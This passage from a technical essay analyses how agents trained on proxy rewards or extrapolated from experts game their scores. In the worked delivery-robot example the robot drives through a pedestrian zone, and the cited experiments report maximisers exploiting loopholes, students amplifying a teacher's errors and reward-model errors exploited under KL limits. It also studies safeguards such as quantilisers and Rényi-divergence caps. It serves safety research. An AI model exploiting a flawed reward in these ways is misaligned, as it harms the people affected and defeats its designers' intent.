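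q_λ(x) = q₀(x) [q(x)/q₀(x)]^λ / Z

The target is the reference when λ is 0, the expert when λ is 1, and a blend of the two in between. When λ is above 1, the target lies beyond the expert, and the researchers call training towards it ExOPD. If the reference produces every outcome equally often, extrapolation is the same as sharpening with α = λ.

One can also read q_λ as the expert's own distribution tilted by the reward log(q/q₀), with β = 1/(λ − 1). For example, λ = 1.25 gives β = 4, and λ = 2 gives β = 1.

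### A novice and an experienced courier

Suppose the novice is late with probability 0.60, on time with probability 0.3709, early with probability 0.029 and in the pedestrian zone with probability 0.0001. The novice's mean true value is 0.427, and the experienced courier's is 0.778. Compared with the novice, the experienced courier is late half as often, on time 1.62 times as often, early 3.41 times as often and in the pedestrian zone ten times as often.

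Extrapolating with λ = 2 multiplies the courier's probabilities by these ratios, which gives 0.150, 0.971, 0.338 and 0.010. Dividing these by their sum, 1.469, gives the fourth row of the table.

| λ | Late | On time | Early | Pedestrian zone | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the novice) | 0.600 | 0.371 | 0.029 | 0.0001 | 0.427 |
| 1 (the courier) | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.778 |
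| 1.25 | 0.237 | 0.635 | 0.126 | 0.002 | 0.854 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.661 | 0.230 | 0.007 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.542 | 0.398 | 0.034 | 0.648 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.338 | 0.524 | 0.133 | −1.275 |

At λ = 2 the robot beats the courier by a wide margin. It also beats 0.883, the best result from tilting by the speed score, even though it has no speed score. But it uses the pedestrian zone almost seven times as often as the courier. By λ = 3 its mean true value drops to about 0.65, below the courier's.

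The courier takes the shortcut more often than the novice does, so extrapolation amplifies that habit along with the good ones. Each increase of 1 in λ multiplies the shortcut's weight by ten. Because the shortcut has the highest courier-to-novice ratio of the four outcomes, in the limit the robot drives through the zone on every delivery.

As with tilting, mean true value rises only while true value and the reward have a positive covariance under the current target. Here the covariance is 0.33 at λ = 1, reaches zero just above λ = 2, where true value peaks, and is −0.88 at λ = 3. Designers who know only that the courier is better than the novice on average can't tell where this peak lies, or even whether true value is still rising at λ = 1.

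The result also depends on the novice's few trips through the zone. If the novice had used the zone in 2 deliveries per thousand, with correspondingly fewer on-time deliveries, the courier would use it half as often as the novice. Setting λ = 3 would then give a mean true value of 1.38, with fewer than one trip in 10,000 through the zone. Such small frequencies are hard to measure. A log of 1,000 deliveries by the original novice has a 90 per cent chance of containing no trip through the zone. If it contains none and the courier's log contains one, the estimated ratio is infinite.

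### Using known mistakes as the reference

Designers can avoid part of this problem by choosing a reference that makes the mistakes they most want to prevent. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (Hoang, Mai and colleagues, 2025), the reference is a set of undesirable demonstrations. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

KL(d || d_good) − α KL(d || d_bad)

where d is the agent's occupancy measure. DemoDICE, by contrast, adds its second divergence, which keeps the agent near both datasets. The minus sign in ContraDICE pushes the agent away from the bad one.

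If the agent could choose any occupancy measure it liked, the solution would be the extrapolated target with the bad data as its reference and

λ = 1/(1 − α)

so α = 0.5 would give λ = 2. In practice the environment's transition rules restrict which occupancy measures the agent can reach. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is convex for α up to 1, which means that any local minimum is also the best solution. At α = 1 the entropy terms cancel, λ becomes infinite, and the agent simply maximises log(d_good/d_bad).

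ContraDICE was tested on 18 datasets from simulated walking, grasping and kitchen tasks. On the walking tasks, the agent received one expert trajectory, ten bad ones from random or mediocre agents, and a large unlabelled collection that included 30 more expert trajectories. Across all 18, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, compared with 78.8 for a version that ignored the bad examples and 103.6 for the experts. It scored above the expert on three datasets, each time by less than one standard deviation.

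Here extrapolation mostly made up for a shortage of good demonstrations. The agent learned from the bad examples which parts of the unlabelled data to avoid, which brought it close to the expert's level but not clearly above it.

### Results with language models

When a language model generates text, the text is the outcome. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing outside it intervenes between tokens, so it controls the entire outcome, unlike the courier who finds that the ferry has gone. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training a student to match a teacher's texts is a case of outcome matching.

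In on-policy distillation the student writes answers to a set of prompts, and the teacher evaluates every token. A token's score is

log(teacher/student) + (λ − 1) log(teacher/reference)

where each name stands for the probability that model gives the token. With λ = 1 the second term disappears and the student learns to match the teacher. In practice the training program credits each token only with its own score and ignores its effect on later tokens. When λ is above 1, this gives a somewhat different target from extrapolating the probabilities of whole texts, for the same reason that sharpening each word differs from sharpening a whole answer.

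Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model Qwen3-4B on mathematics and another on programming. These copies served as teachers, and the original model was both the student and the reference. The table gives average percentage scores on four sets of competition mathematics problems and three sets of programming problems.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
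| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student after plain matching (λ = 1) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student after extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Plain matching brought the student level with its teacher, as the theory predicts, and extrapolation put it slightly ahead. With λ = 1.25, the target is 25 per cent further from the original model than the teacher is, measured in log-probability, but the student's 2.0-point lead over the teacher in mathematics is only about 7 per cent of the 30.6 points the teacher gained over the original model.

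The student's lead over the teacher doesn't seem to come simply from the teacher's training having stopped too early. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's mathematics score to 46.9, while the extrapolated student reached 48.0 after 50 steps of distillation. When the researchers combined both teachers in a single student, it scored 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in programming, again ahead of each specialist.

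Answers grew longer as λ increased, and at λ = 1.5 training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that biases in the models give some tokens excessively large log-ratios, and that a strongly extrapolated student learns to produce those tokens. This is the same kind of failure as the pedestrian zone, but in a language model.

When the teacher was much larger than the student, extrapolation improved the student's score but left it well below the teacher's. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 42.6 with plain matching and 45.3 with λ = 1.25. A 1.7-billion-parameter student went from 23.1 to 25.4.

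In such cases the choice of reference also matters. The log-ratio between a large teacher and a small student mixes what the teacher learned in training with differences due to size. Comparing the teacher with an earlier version of itself removes the differences due to size. Yang and colleagues found that this improved results further, though it requires access to the earlier version and more computation.

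The measured benefit can also depend on how long the test allows answers to be. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the mathematics set-up with a smaller student and a shorter training run. Larger values of λ lowered accuracy when the test cut off answers at about 16,000 tokens and raised it when the limit was about 32,000. The extrapolated students wrote longer answers, so the shorter limit cut off more of them.

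### Separating direction from distance

A fixed λ multiplies a log-ratio whose size varies within a text. Setting λ = 1.25 therefore hardly moves the target where the teacher and the reference nearly agree, but can move it a long way where they differ greatly, even if the difference is unreliable.

Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) prove in *D2-OPD* that errors that look negligible on average can then dominate the target. For example, suppose the correct log-ratio is zero everywhere, but the estimate is 9.2 for a group of tokens with a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the teacher, and zero for all other tokens. Averaged over the teacher's choices, the squared error is only about 0.008. But exp(9.2) is roughly 10,000, so a target with λ = 2 gives these tokens about half of its probability.

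Their method, D²-OPD, chooses a direction first and then decides separately how far to go. At each prefix, meaning the text written so far, it looks for the next-token distribution p that maximises

(1 − κ) Σ p(a) d(a) − κ KL(p || teacher)

subject to KL(p || teacher) ≤ ε. Here a is a possible next token and d(a) is a score that sets the direction. The solution multiplies the teacher's probabilities by exp(b × d(a)). The strength b equals (1 − κ)/κ if that respects the limit, and otherwise the largest value that does. With the usual setting κ = 0.05, b can be as high as 19, which corresponds to λ = 20. The hard limit therefore does much of the work. In one experiment it applied at more than 60 per cent of positions early in training, and typically at about a third of them later on.

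The usual limit was ε = 1 nat, which is fairly loose because it lets the target put all its probability on any token that the teacher gives at least 37 per cent probability. When the target is already at the limit, doubling every score doesn't change it, just as changing the company's scoring scale didn't affect the delivery robot when its distance was capped.

Fang and colleagues set the direction by combining two log-ratios, one comparing the teacher with its own earlier version and the other comparing it with the untrained student. The comparison with the model nearer the teacher gets more weight. If the teacher is twice as far from the student as from its earlier version, the comparison with the earlier version gets 80 per cent of the weight.

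They then train the student with forward KL. With reverse KL, a token the student rarely produces has almost no influence on training, even if the target gives it a high probability.

They tested the method on three pairs of Qwen3 models. The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems. The teacher's earlier version was not available for the last row, so the student was the only reference.

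| Student | Before training | Plain matching | ExOPD | D²-OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 19.58 | 27.57 | 32.08 | 47.19 | 77.80 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 4.84 | 14.22 | 20.02 | 22.31 | 34.67 |
| 8 billion parameters | 27.35 | 38.91 | 33.78 | 46.27 | 78.44 |

D²-OPD had the best average of the trained students in each case, but no student passed its teacher, on average or on any single problem set. The students closed between 37 and 59 per cent of the initial gap. In the last row, ExOPD did worse than plain matching. These results support using extrapolation to teach a smaller model faster, but provide little evidence about exceeding an expert.

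Turning off extrapolation lowered the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 47.19 to 34.22, and removing only the hard limit lowered it to 43.30. But relaxing the limit from 1 nat to 16 raised the 8-billion-parameter student's score from 43.21 to 48.45. A limit of 16 nats would permit a target that always chooses a token the teacher picks once in nine million times, provided that token is among the teacher's 16 most probable. So the setting with the best mathematics score may restrain the student very little. Each score came from a single training run, and Fang and colleagues did not test for harmful behaviour.

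A hard limit can restrict how common a rare outcome becomes, but it doesn't correct a bad direction. In the delivery example, a limit of 0.16 nats from the courier stops extrapolation at λ = 2, close to the best point. A limit of 0.56 nats allows λ = 3, where the robot is worse than the courier. We can't tell from the two couriers' records which limit to choose.

### Extrapolating changes inside the model

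Other researchers extrapolate the model's internal calculations instead of its output probabilities. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates that list in successive layers. A final step, called the head, converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, run the teacher and its earlier version on the same text and subtract their hidden states. Their method, RIDE, trains the student towards

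teacher + (λ − 1)(teacher − earlier version)

at every layer. If the head is the same in all the models, converting this target into probabilities gives the same extrapolated target as before.

RIDE works with hidden states for two reasons. First, the head transmits some changes much more weakly than others. In one model, the 512 directions it transmits least contained 79.8 per cent of the change produced by reinforcement learning, but only 30.0 per cent of the change in the head's output. Second, ExOPD estimates the log-ratio from a single sampled token, and its extrapolation term adds noise whose variance grows with (λ − 1)², whereas RIDE calculates its target exactly for a given text.

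The table compares methods on four pairs of models. In each pair the student starts from the teacher's earlier version. The scores are averages on competition mathematics, with λ = 1.25 for ExOPD and RIDE.

| Original model | Student before training | Teacher | Matching hidden states | ExOPD | RIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.00 | 55.30 | 54.50 | 49.87 | 56.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.82 | 65.59 | 62.01 | 48.75 | 66.07 |
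| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.99 | 13.01 | 10.94 | 6.95 | 13.33 |
| Phi-4-mini | 15.13 | 17.96 | 17.33 | 12.22 | 18.30 |

RIDE's average was higher than the teacher's on all four pairs, but on three of them the lead was within one standard deviation across training runs. So the evidence that RIDE exceeds the teacher is weak, though there is stronger evidence that it improves on plain matching.

ExOPD scored below its teacher on every pair, and below the untrained student on three. Yang and colleagues' results were very different. One difference is that reinforcement learning had improved the teachers on those three pairs by only 2.8 to 6.0 points, compared with 30.6 for Yang and colleagues' mathematics teacher. A small improvement leaves less signal to extrapolate, while much of the noise remains. That can't be the whole explanation, because ExOPD also scored below its teacher on the first pair, where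 the teacher had gained 16.3 points.

Li, Chen and colleagues also moved the target by the same distance in a random direction. On the first pair, this scored 55.04, compared with 54.50 for plain matching and 56.38 for RIDE, so the direction accounted for most of the gain but perhaps not all. In single runs at several values of λ, scores peaked at λ = 1.25 and fell below plain matching at λ = 1.5.

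The student also went past the target. Its final hidden states moved 1.69 times as far along the teacher's direction of change as the teacher had, while the target was 1.25 times as far. Setting λ therefore doesn't limit how far the trained model goes. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that extrapolation could amplify a teacher's biases and errors, and that the student trains on hidden states that no existing model has. They recommend separate safety tests before anyone deploys such a student.

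A model can also extrapolate its own progress. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) alternates between reinforcement learning on checked answers and training towards an extrapolation of the model's latest update. The target moves ahead as the model improves, so no fixed teacher limits how good the model can get. *RISE* outperformed reinforcement learning alone in mathematics, science, programming and multi-step tasks, but took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long to train.

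Successful extrapolation depends on the checked answers. Extrapolation amplifies any update, good or bad, and only the external check gives a reason to think the latest update was an improvement.

### When bad habits are part of the difference

Going by the delivery example, extrapolation should amplify any bad habit that is more common in the expert than in the reference. Li, Jiang and colleagues measured this effect. They gave models a list of eight shopping results to score, and trained the teacher to stop one item early in about a fifth of its answers. The untrained student was the reference.

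One student made this mistake in 1.3 per cent of its answers before training, and its teacher made it in 19.4 per cent. Plain matching raised the student's error rate by 19.8 percentage points, to roughly the teacher's level. Training with λ = 1.40 raised it by 48.1 points, to about 49 per cent, two and a half times the teacher's rate. The formula for the extrapolated target predicts about 43 per cent in that case.

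Correcting one bad habit can also give the student another. A different student never stopped early but often ran past the end of the list. Training it on the flawed teacher stopped the overruns, but raised early stopping by 9.0 points with plain matching and by 94.6 points with λ = 1.40. Training it on a teacher without the flaw also stopped the overruns, and left early stopping at 0.2 per cent or less. In both cases the student learned to end its lists sooner, and extrapolation took that change much too far.

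Students that almost never made the mistake at the start mostly did not learn it during 42 training steps, even with λ = 1.40. The extrapolated target gave the mistake a high probability, but these students learned it slowly because reverse KL changes a token's probability roughly in proportion to how often the student already produces it. When the researchers trained for 210 steps with plain matching, one student learned to make the mistake about as often as the teacher in three of eight runs.

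Ordinary tests can miss such an error. Engineers often evaluate a model on its most probable answer. For one student, those answers stayed almost perfect while its randomly sampled answers contained the mistake as often as the teacher's. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before training, how often the student makes each of the teacher's errors, and checking sampled answers afterwards.

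## How much harm can a limited departure from the expert allow?

Tilting can amplify a scoring error and extrapolation can amplify a bad habit, so designers often limit how far the agent may move from the expert. How much safety this provides depends on how they measure the distance. Suppose the expert produces a harmful outcome with a small probability ρ, and nobody has told the agent it is harmful. A cap on the density ratio keeps that outcome rare, because the agent can make it at most a fixed number of times more common. But a limit on the KL divergence allows the agent to make it thousands of times more common.

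### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a score. A quantiliser ranks the expert's outcomes by proxy reward, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and chooses randomly among them, with the same relative frequencies as the expert. It imitates the expert when q = 1, and as q approaches zero it chooses the highest-scoring outcome that the expert ever produces.

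Since q now stands for a fraction, write e(x) for the expert's probability of outcome x and p(x) for the agent's. The outcomes that the quantiliser keeps have a total probability of q under the expert, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives the other outcomes a probability of zero, and it keeps only part of an outcome that straddles the boundary. For every outcome, then,

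p(x) ≤ e(x)/q

Adding this up over all the outcomes in an event shows that an event with probability ρ under the expert has probability at most ρ/q under the quantiliser.

The same inequality limits expected harm. Let c(x) be the cost of outcome x, which may be zero but never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding over all outcomes gives

Σ p(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ e(x) c(x)

According to the summary of Taylor's work in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantiliser with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expert's expected cost, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. This bound holds for every cost function, so designers do not need to know which one applies.

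Taylor also proved that quantilisers achieve the highest mean proxy reward of any agent whose expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the expert's, whatever the cost function. This guarantee must hold even when the cost is 1 for a single outcome x and 0 for the rest, which requires p(x) ≤ e(x)/q. Since x can be any outcome, the guarantee is equivalent to a cap of 1/q on the density ratio. The quantiliser maximises mean proxy reward under this cap by giving the best-scoring outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

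Best-of-n sampling also caps the density ratio, at n, but it achieves less true value than a quantiliser with the same cap. Best-of-ten sampling sends the robot through the pedestrian zone in about 1 per cent of deliveries and has a mean true value of 1.43. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 sends the robot there equally often and has a mean true value of 1.78.

MIRI describes quantilising as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough result. An ordinary satisficer could reach a good enough score by building a maximiser and handing it the task. A quantiliser is unlikely to do this if the expert almost never does.

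### What a KL limit allows

To compare this with a KL limit of ε nats, divide the outcomes into the harmful event and everything else. Let w be the agent's probability of the harmful event. Merging outcomes into groups never increases a KL divergence, so the limit implies

w log(w/ρ) + (1 − w) log[(1 − w)/(1 − ρ)] ≤ ε

Splitting the logarithms turns the left side into

w log(1/ρ) + (1 − w) log[1/(1 − ρ)] − H(w)

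where H(w) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities w and 1 − w. The middle term is never negative, and H(w) is never more than log 2. Dropping the one and replacing the other gives

w ≤ (ε + log 2)/log(1/ρ)

Fang and colleagues prove this bound for groups of tokens that a teacher rarely chooses, but the same argument applies to the outcomes of a delivery.

The expert's probability appears only inside a logarithm, so the bound shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer. With a limit of 2.30 nats, the bound is 43 per cent for an event that the expert produces once in a thousand times and 22 per cent for one in a million. Solving the original inequality numerically shows that these bounds are close to tight, since an agent within the limit can reach 43 and 20 per cent. A density-ratio cap of 10 also keeps the agent within 2.30 nats of the expert, since log 10 = 2.30, but it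 limits the probabilities of the two events to 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent.

The simple bound is too pessimistic for small ε. At ρ = 0.001 it is at least 10 per cent, even when ε is zero and the agent matches the expert exactly. The original inequality shows that a limit of 0.014 nats would keep the robot's use of the pedestrian zone to at most 1 per cent. But tilting within that limit could raise the mean speed score by only about 0.1, whereas the quantiliser with q = 0.1 raises it by 1.2.

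A fixed penalty weight guarantees even less than a KL limit, because a large enough error in the reward outweighs any β.

### The delivery example

The courier is early in exactly a tenth of deliveries, including those through the pedestrian zone. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 therefore keeps all the early deliveries and nothing else. It uses the zone in 0.001/0.1 = 1 per cent of deliveries and arrives early by a permitted route in the other 99 per cent.

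| q | KL from courier (nats) | Largest density ratio | Pedestrian zone | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the courier) | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.2% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 10 | 1% | 2.02 | 1.78 |
| 0.01 | 2.45 | 100 | 10% | 2.20 | −0.20 |

The tilted target with β = 0.5 has a smaller KL divergence from the courier than the quantiliser with q = 0.1 (1.57 nats against 2.30), yet 22.7 per cent of its deliveries go through the zone. This is possible because the divergence averages the log-ratio over everything the agent does. The quantiliser's divergence comes from making ordinary early arrivals ten times as common. The tilted target makes them only about four times as common but makes trips through the zone 227 times as common.

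Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the robot only another 0.15 nats from the courier but makes trips through the zone ten times as common. Below q = 0.1, the robot can select nothing better than an early arrival, so each further reduction only discards permitted early arrivals and keeps all the trips through the zone. The robot's mean true value falls below the courier's when q drops below about 0.018. A density-ratio cap limits the harm but does not guarantee that the robot is better than the courier.

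Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a guarantee that includes both the gain and the loss. Write the true value as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k under the expert, then

mean true value ≥ mean proxy reward − k/q

For the courier, the hidden part is −24 for a trip through the zone and 0 otherwise, so k = 0.024. With q = 0.1 the guarantee is 2.02 − 0.24 = 1.78, and with q = 0.01 it is 2.20 − 2.40 = −0.20. Both equal the actual values in the table because the courier is the worst case the guarantee allows for, with all the hidden loss falling on the outcome that the speed score ranks highest.

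The agent must randomise to stay within the cap. Carey warns that methods which pick one action to maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the expert can incur unlimited losses when actions vary continuously, because any single action then has zero probability under the expert. Picking one action is also dangerous when there are only four outcomes. A robot that always chooses the outcome with the highest value of speed score + 0.4 log e(x) drives through the pedestrian zone on every delivery, a thousand times as often as the courier.

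### Distances between the two

KL divergence and the density-ratio cap belong to a single family, the Rényi divergences:

D_α(p || e) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ p(x) [p(x)/e(x)]^(α − 1)

As α, called the order, approaches 1, the formula becomes the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, the largest density ratio dominates the sum, and the formula becomes the logarithm of that ratio. In the post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (2016), Taylor, writing as jessicata, considers an agent that maximises its mean score minus a multiple of this divergence. The best distribution is the tilted target at order 1 and a quantiliser at infinite order. The orders in between give agents that are partly like each.

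The effect on rare events follows from the same grouping as before. Merging outcomes never increases a Rényi divergence either, and keeping only the harmful event's term in the sum shows that, for orders above 1,

w ≤ [ρ exp(ε)]^((α − 1)/α)

At infinite order the exponent is 1, and with ε = log(1/q) the bound is ρ/q again. At order 2 the exponent is one half, so the bound shrinks as the square root of ρ. The table compares three orders, all with the same limit of log 10 (2.30 nats). At order 1 the exponent is zero, so the first column of limits uses the logarithmic bound.

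| Expert's probability | KL limit (order 1) | Order 2 | Density-ratio cap (infinite order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 43% | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 22% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 14% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |

Order 2 already protects much better than KL against very rare events. The chi-squared divergence equals exp(D_2) − 1, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. This helps explain why the chi-squared penalty kept the delivery robot out of the pedestrian zone better than reverse KL did at the same speed score. Orders below 1 protect less than KL. At order zero, the penalty is zero as long as the agent gives each of the expert's outcomes some probability, however small, so the agent can spend almost all its time on the highest-scoring outcome.

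An agent trained on samples does not get the full protection of infinite order. Taylor suggests estimating the penalty from the largest density ratio in a batch of the agent's outcomes. A robot that uses the pedestrian zone in 1 per cent of deliveries has a 37 per cent chance of making no such trip in a batch of 100, and the estimate then misses that ratio. A true quantiliser avoids this problem because it selects from samples of the expert's behaviour, although a small q requires many samples for each choice.

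### When scoring errors can be enormous

The speed score overrates the pedestrian zone by 24 points, a large but fixed error. A score learned from data might occasionally be wrong by millions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what a KL penalty can guarantee in that situation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as true value plus an error and distinguish two kinds of error. An error is light-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls at least exponentially as t grows, as it does for a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

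If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the expert, an agent can provably have a mean proxy reward as high as you like while its KL divergence from the expert is as close to zero as you like. For any constant c, the agent can raise the probability of scores above a large threshold t to c/t, which contributes at least c to the mean because each of those scores is at least t. The KL divergence is then about (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the expert's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

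For example, suppose the scoring system misjudges some routes, and the courier's routes have an error above t points with probability 1/t³. A robot could take routes with errors above a million points in one of every 10,000 deliveries and otherwise behave like the courier. This would add more than 100 points to its mean speed score, yet the robot would be 0.003 nats from the courier. If it chose routes with errors above a billion points, it could get the same gain by taking them far less often, and it would be about 0.000005 nats from the courier.

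True value need not improve at all, because the robot delivers parcels exactly as the courier does in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. Kwa and colleagues show that if true value is light-tailed, its mean must approach the expert's as the KL divergence approaches zero. They use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for a huge proxy reward with no more true value than before training. Despite the name, the theorem shows only a lack of benefit. Serious harm would also require the overrated outcomes to be very bad.

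If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t) instead, log(1/P) would equal t, and the KL divergence required would stay at about c nats however large t became. The robot would need a divergence of roughly 100 nats to gain its extra 100 points. Mroueh, whose square-root limit applies to tails like a bell curve's, also shows that the gain in mean reward grows at most in proportion to the KL divergence when the tail is exponential.

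The penalty works as designers hope when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that mean true value then rises without limit as β approaches zero. A very high score is then evidence of high true value, because a large error alone is too unlikely to explain it.

A density-ratio cap prevents the runaway scores directly. In the route example, the robot raises the chance of an error of more than a million points from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴, a ratio of 10¹⁴. With a cap of 10, the chance could rise only to 10⁻¹⁷, and the average error size could be at most ten times the courier's. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limits on Rényi divergence also keep reward inflation bounded. The proof requires the tail to fall at least as fast as exp(−t^a) for some positive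 a. This condition allows some heavy tails but excludes the 1/t³ tail in the route example.

However, capping the ratio does not make a bad score useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied agents that sample only outcomes scoring above a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the score's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, mean true value returns to the expert's average as the threshold rises, because the highest-scoring outcomes are then mostly those with the largest errors. A quantiliser with a very small q would therefore gain nothing from such a score.

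### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, networks trained to predict which texts people prefer. The models were a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts both looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, with a somewhat heavier tail than a bell curve. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because a language model in training starts from ordinary text.

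Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it (log-probability about −1,340). If a model wrote that sequence in 1 per cent of its answers, its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats, but its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03. Exploiting such errors would therefore require a large KL divergence for very little reward.

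These results suggest, but do not prove, that the two reward models are light-tailed. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of the length tested, and a stronger search might find higher scores. The tests also measured the reward, not its error, although a light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual. Both models are small and old by current standards.

Training may also fail to find the worst policies. Kwa and colleagues point out that the policies in their proof are only one of many families that score well, and that with an ordinary penalty the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. An agent can then raise its score by making its exploits more extreme, but to keep the KL divergence fixed it must either exploit the score less often or give up quality elsewhere.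 Once the score is large, giving up quality lowers it much less than exploiting less often does. They think true value would probably end up close to where it started.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is the weakest part of this reassuring result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training too hard on small reward models lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of true value and its errors follow a bell curve, but only mediocre outcomes have errors. Selecting very high scores then yields only mediocre outcomes. The delivery example is more extreme. Its score has no tail beyond 4 points, but its only error is on the worst outcome.

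Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent unlimited inflation but can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose real gains and losses are heavy-tailed. If designers clip its reward, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the score misses benefits

Carey's guarantee assumes that the hidden part of true value is never positive. This fits a score that leaves out only harms, but scores also leave out benefits. Suppose the courier is sometimes late after stopping to help people who have fallen in the street. Those deliveries rank lowest on speed, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 never makes them.

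If the hidden part can be as high as c, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)c/q. With q = 0.1 and c = 1, it falls by 9 points, which would make it useless for the courier. The reduction is large because hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms in the expert's average, making k zero, but the quantiliser may lose the benefits and make the harms ten times as common.

MIRI mentions a related weakness, which is that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Leaving a minute later, for example, might cause or prevent an accident. These effects roughly cancel out for the courier, but they may not for an agent that selects actions on another measure. How serious this is depends on the task. Choosing a faster permitted route seems unlikely to systematically select the rare departure times that cause accidents, unless speed itself causes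 them.

Carey proves that quantilising is not always the best compromise. If the hidden part can never be worse than −c but could be arbitrarily good, either maximising the proxy or imitating the expert gives a guarantee at least as good as that of any quantiliser with q between 0 and 1. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

### Experiments with quantilisers

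Carey also tested quantilisers on three tasks with deliberately faulty proxy rewards. In the first, a car had to escape from a valley as quickly as possible, but its proxy reward was how far to the right it was at each moment. In the second, a simulated one-legged robot had to keep hopping forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy was the game's score, and the true value was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

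People gave 901 demonstrations for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. To make a quantiliser, Carey selected the best-scoring fraction of these demonstrations and trained a network to copy the actions in them. For comparison, other agents copied all the demonstrations or used reinforcement learning to maximise the proxy.

The maximisers exploited the loopholes. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilisers had higher true values than the maximisers on all three tasks. On the hopping task, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger q were not. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

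Only pinball met the conditions of the guarantee, because its hidden part was never positive. The theory is therefore a poor guide to these results. Carey notes two gaps between the theory and the experiments: the agents had only a sample of the expert's behaviour, and the trained networks only approximated the quantiliser's distribution. The amount of data may also have mattered, since a quantiliser trained on the best tenth of the pinball games learns from only 38 games, far fewer than an imitator does.

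### Experts who rarely succeed

A quantiliser cannot do much better than the expert at something the expert almost never achieves. Taylor's post illustrates this with Sudoku. People and machines can both solve the puzzle, but by different methods. A machine that learns to imitate the way people fill in the grid will usually make mistakes. Suppose it produces a correct solution once in a million attempts. A quantiliser based on it with q = 0.01 solves at most one puzzle in 10,000. To solve every puzzle, the quantiliser would need a q of one in a million, and at that setting an equally rare harmful outcome could also become certain.

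The inequality keeps both harm and success rare because the cap applies equally to both. Relaxing the cap by using a lower Rényi order would let the agent solve the puzzle, but perhaps in a way that no person would. Taylor's post suggests that the machine and the human demonstrator may each have to adapt to the other for the solution to be humanlike.

A better reply is to make success more common before quantilising, for example by having the agent write out intermediate steps, which helped Abreu and colleagues' model. An agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts could succeed every time with q = 0.6, if the score identifies the successes, and no harmful outcome would become more than 1.7 times as common. This doesn't help with the unused towpath or any other outcome the expert never produces.

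### Repeated choices

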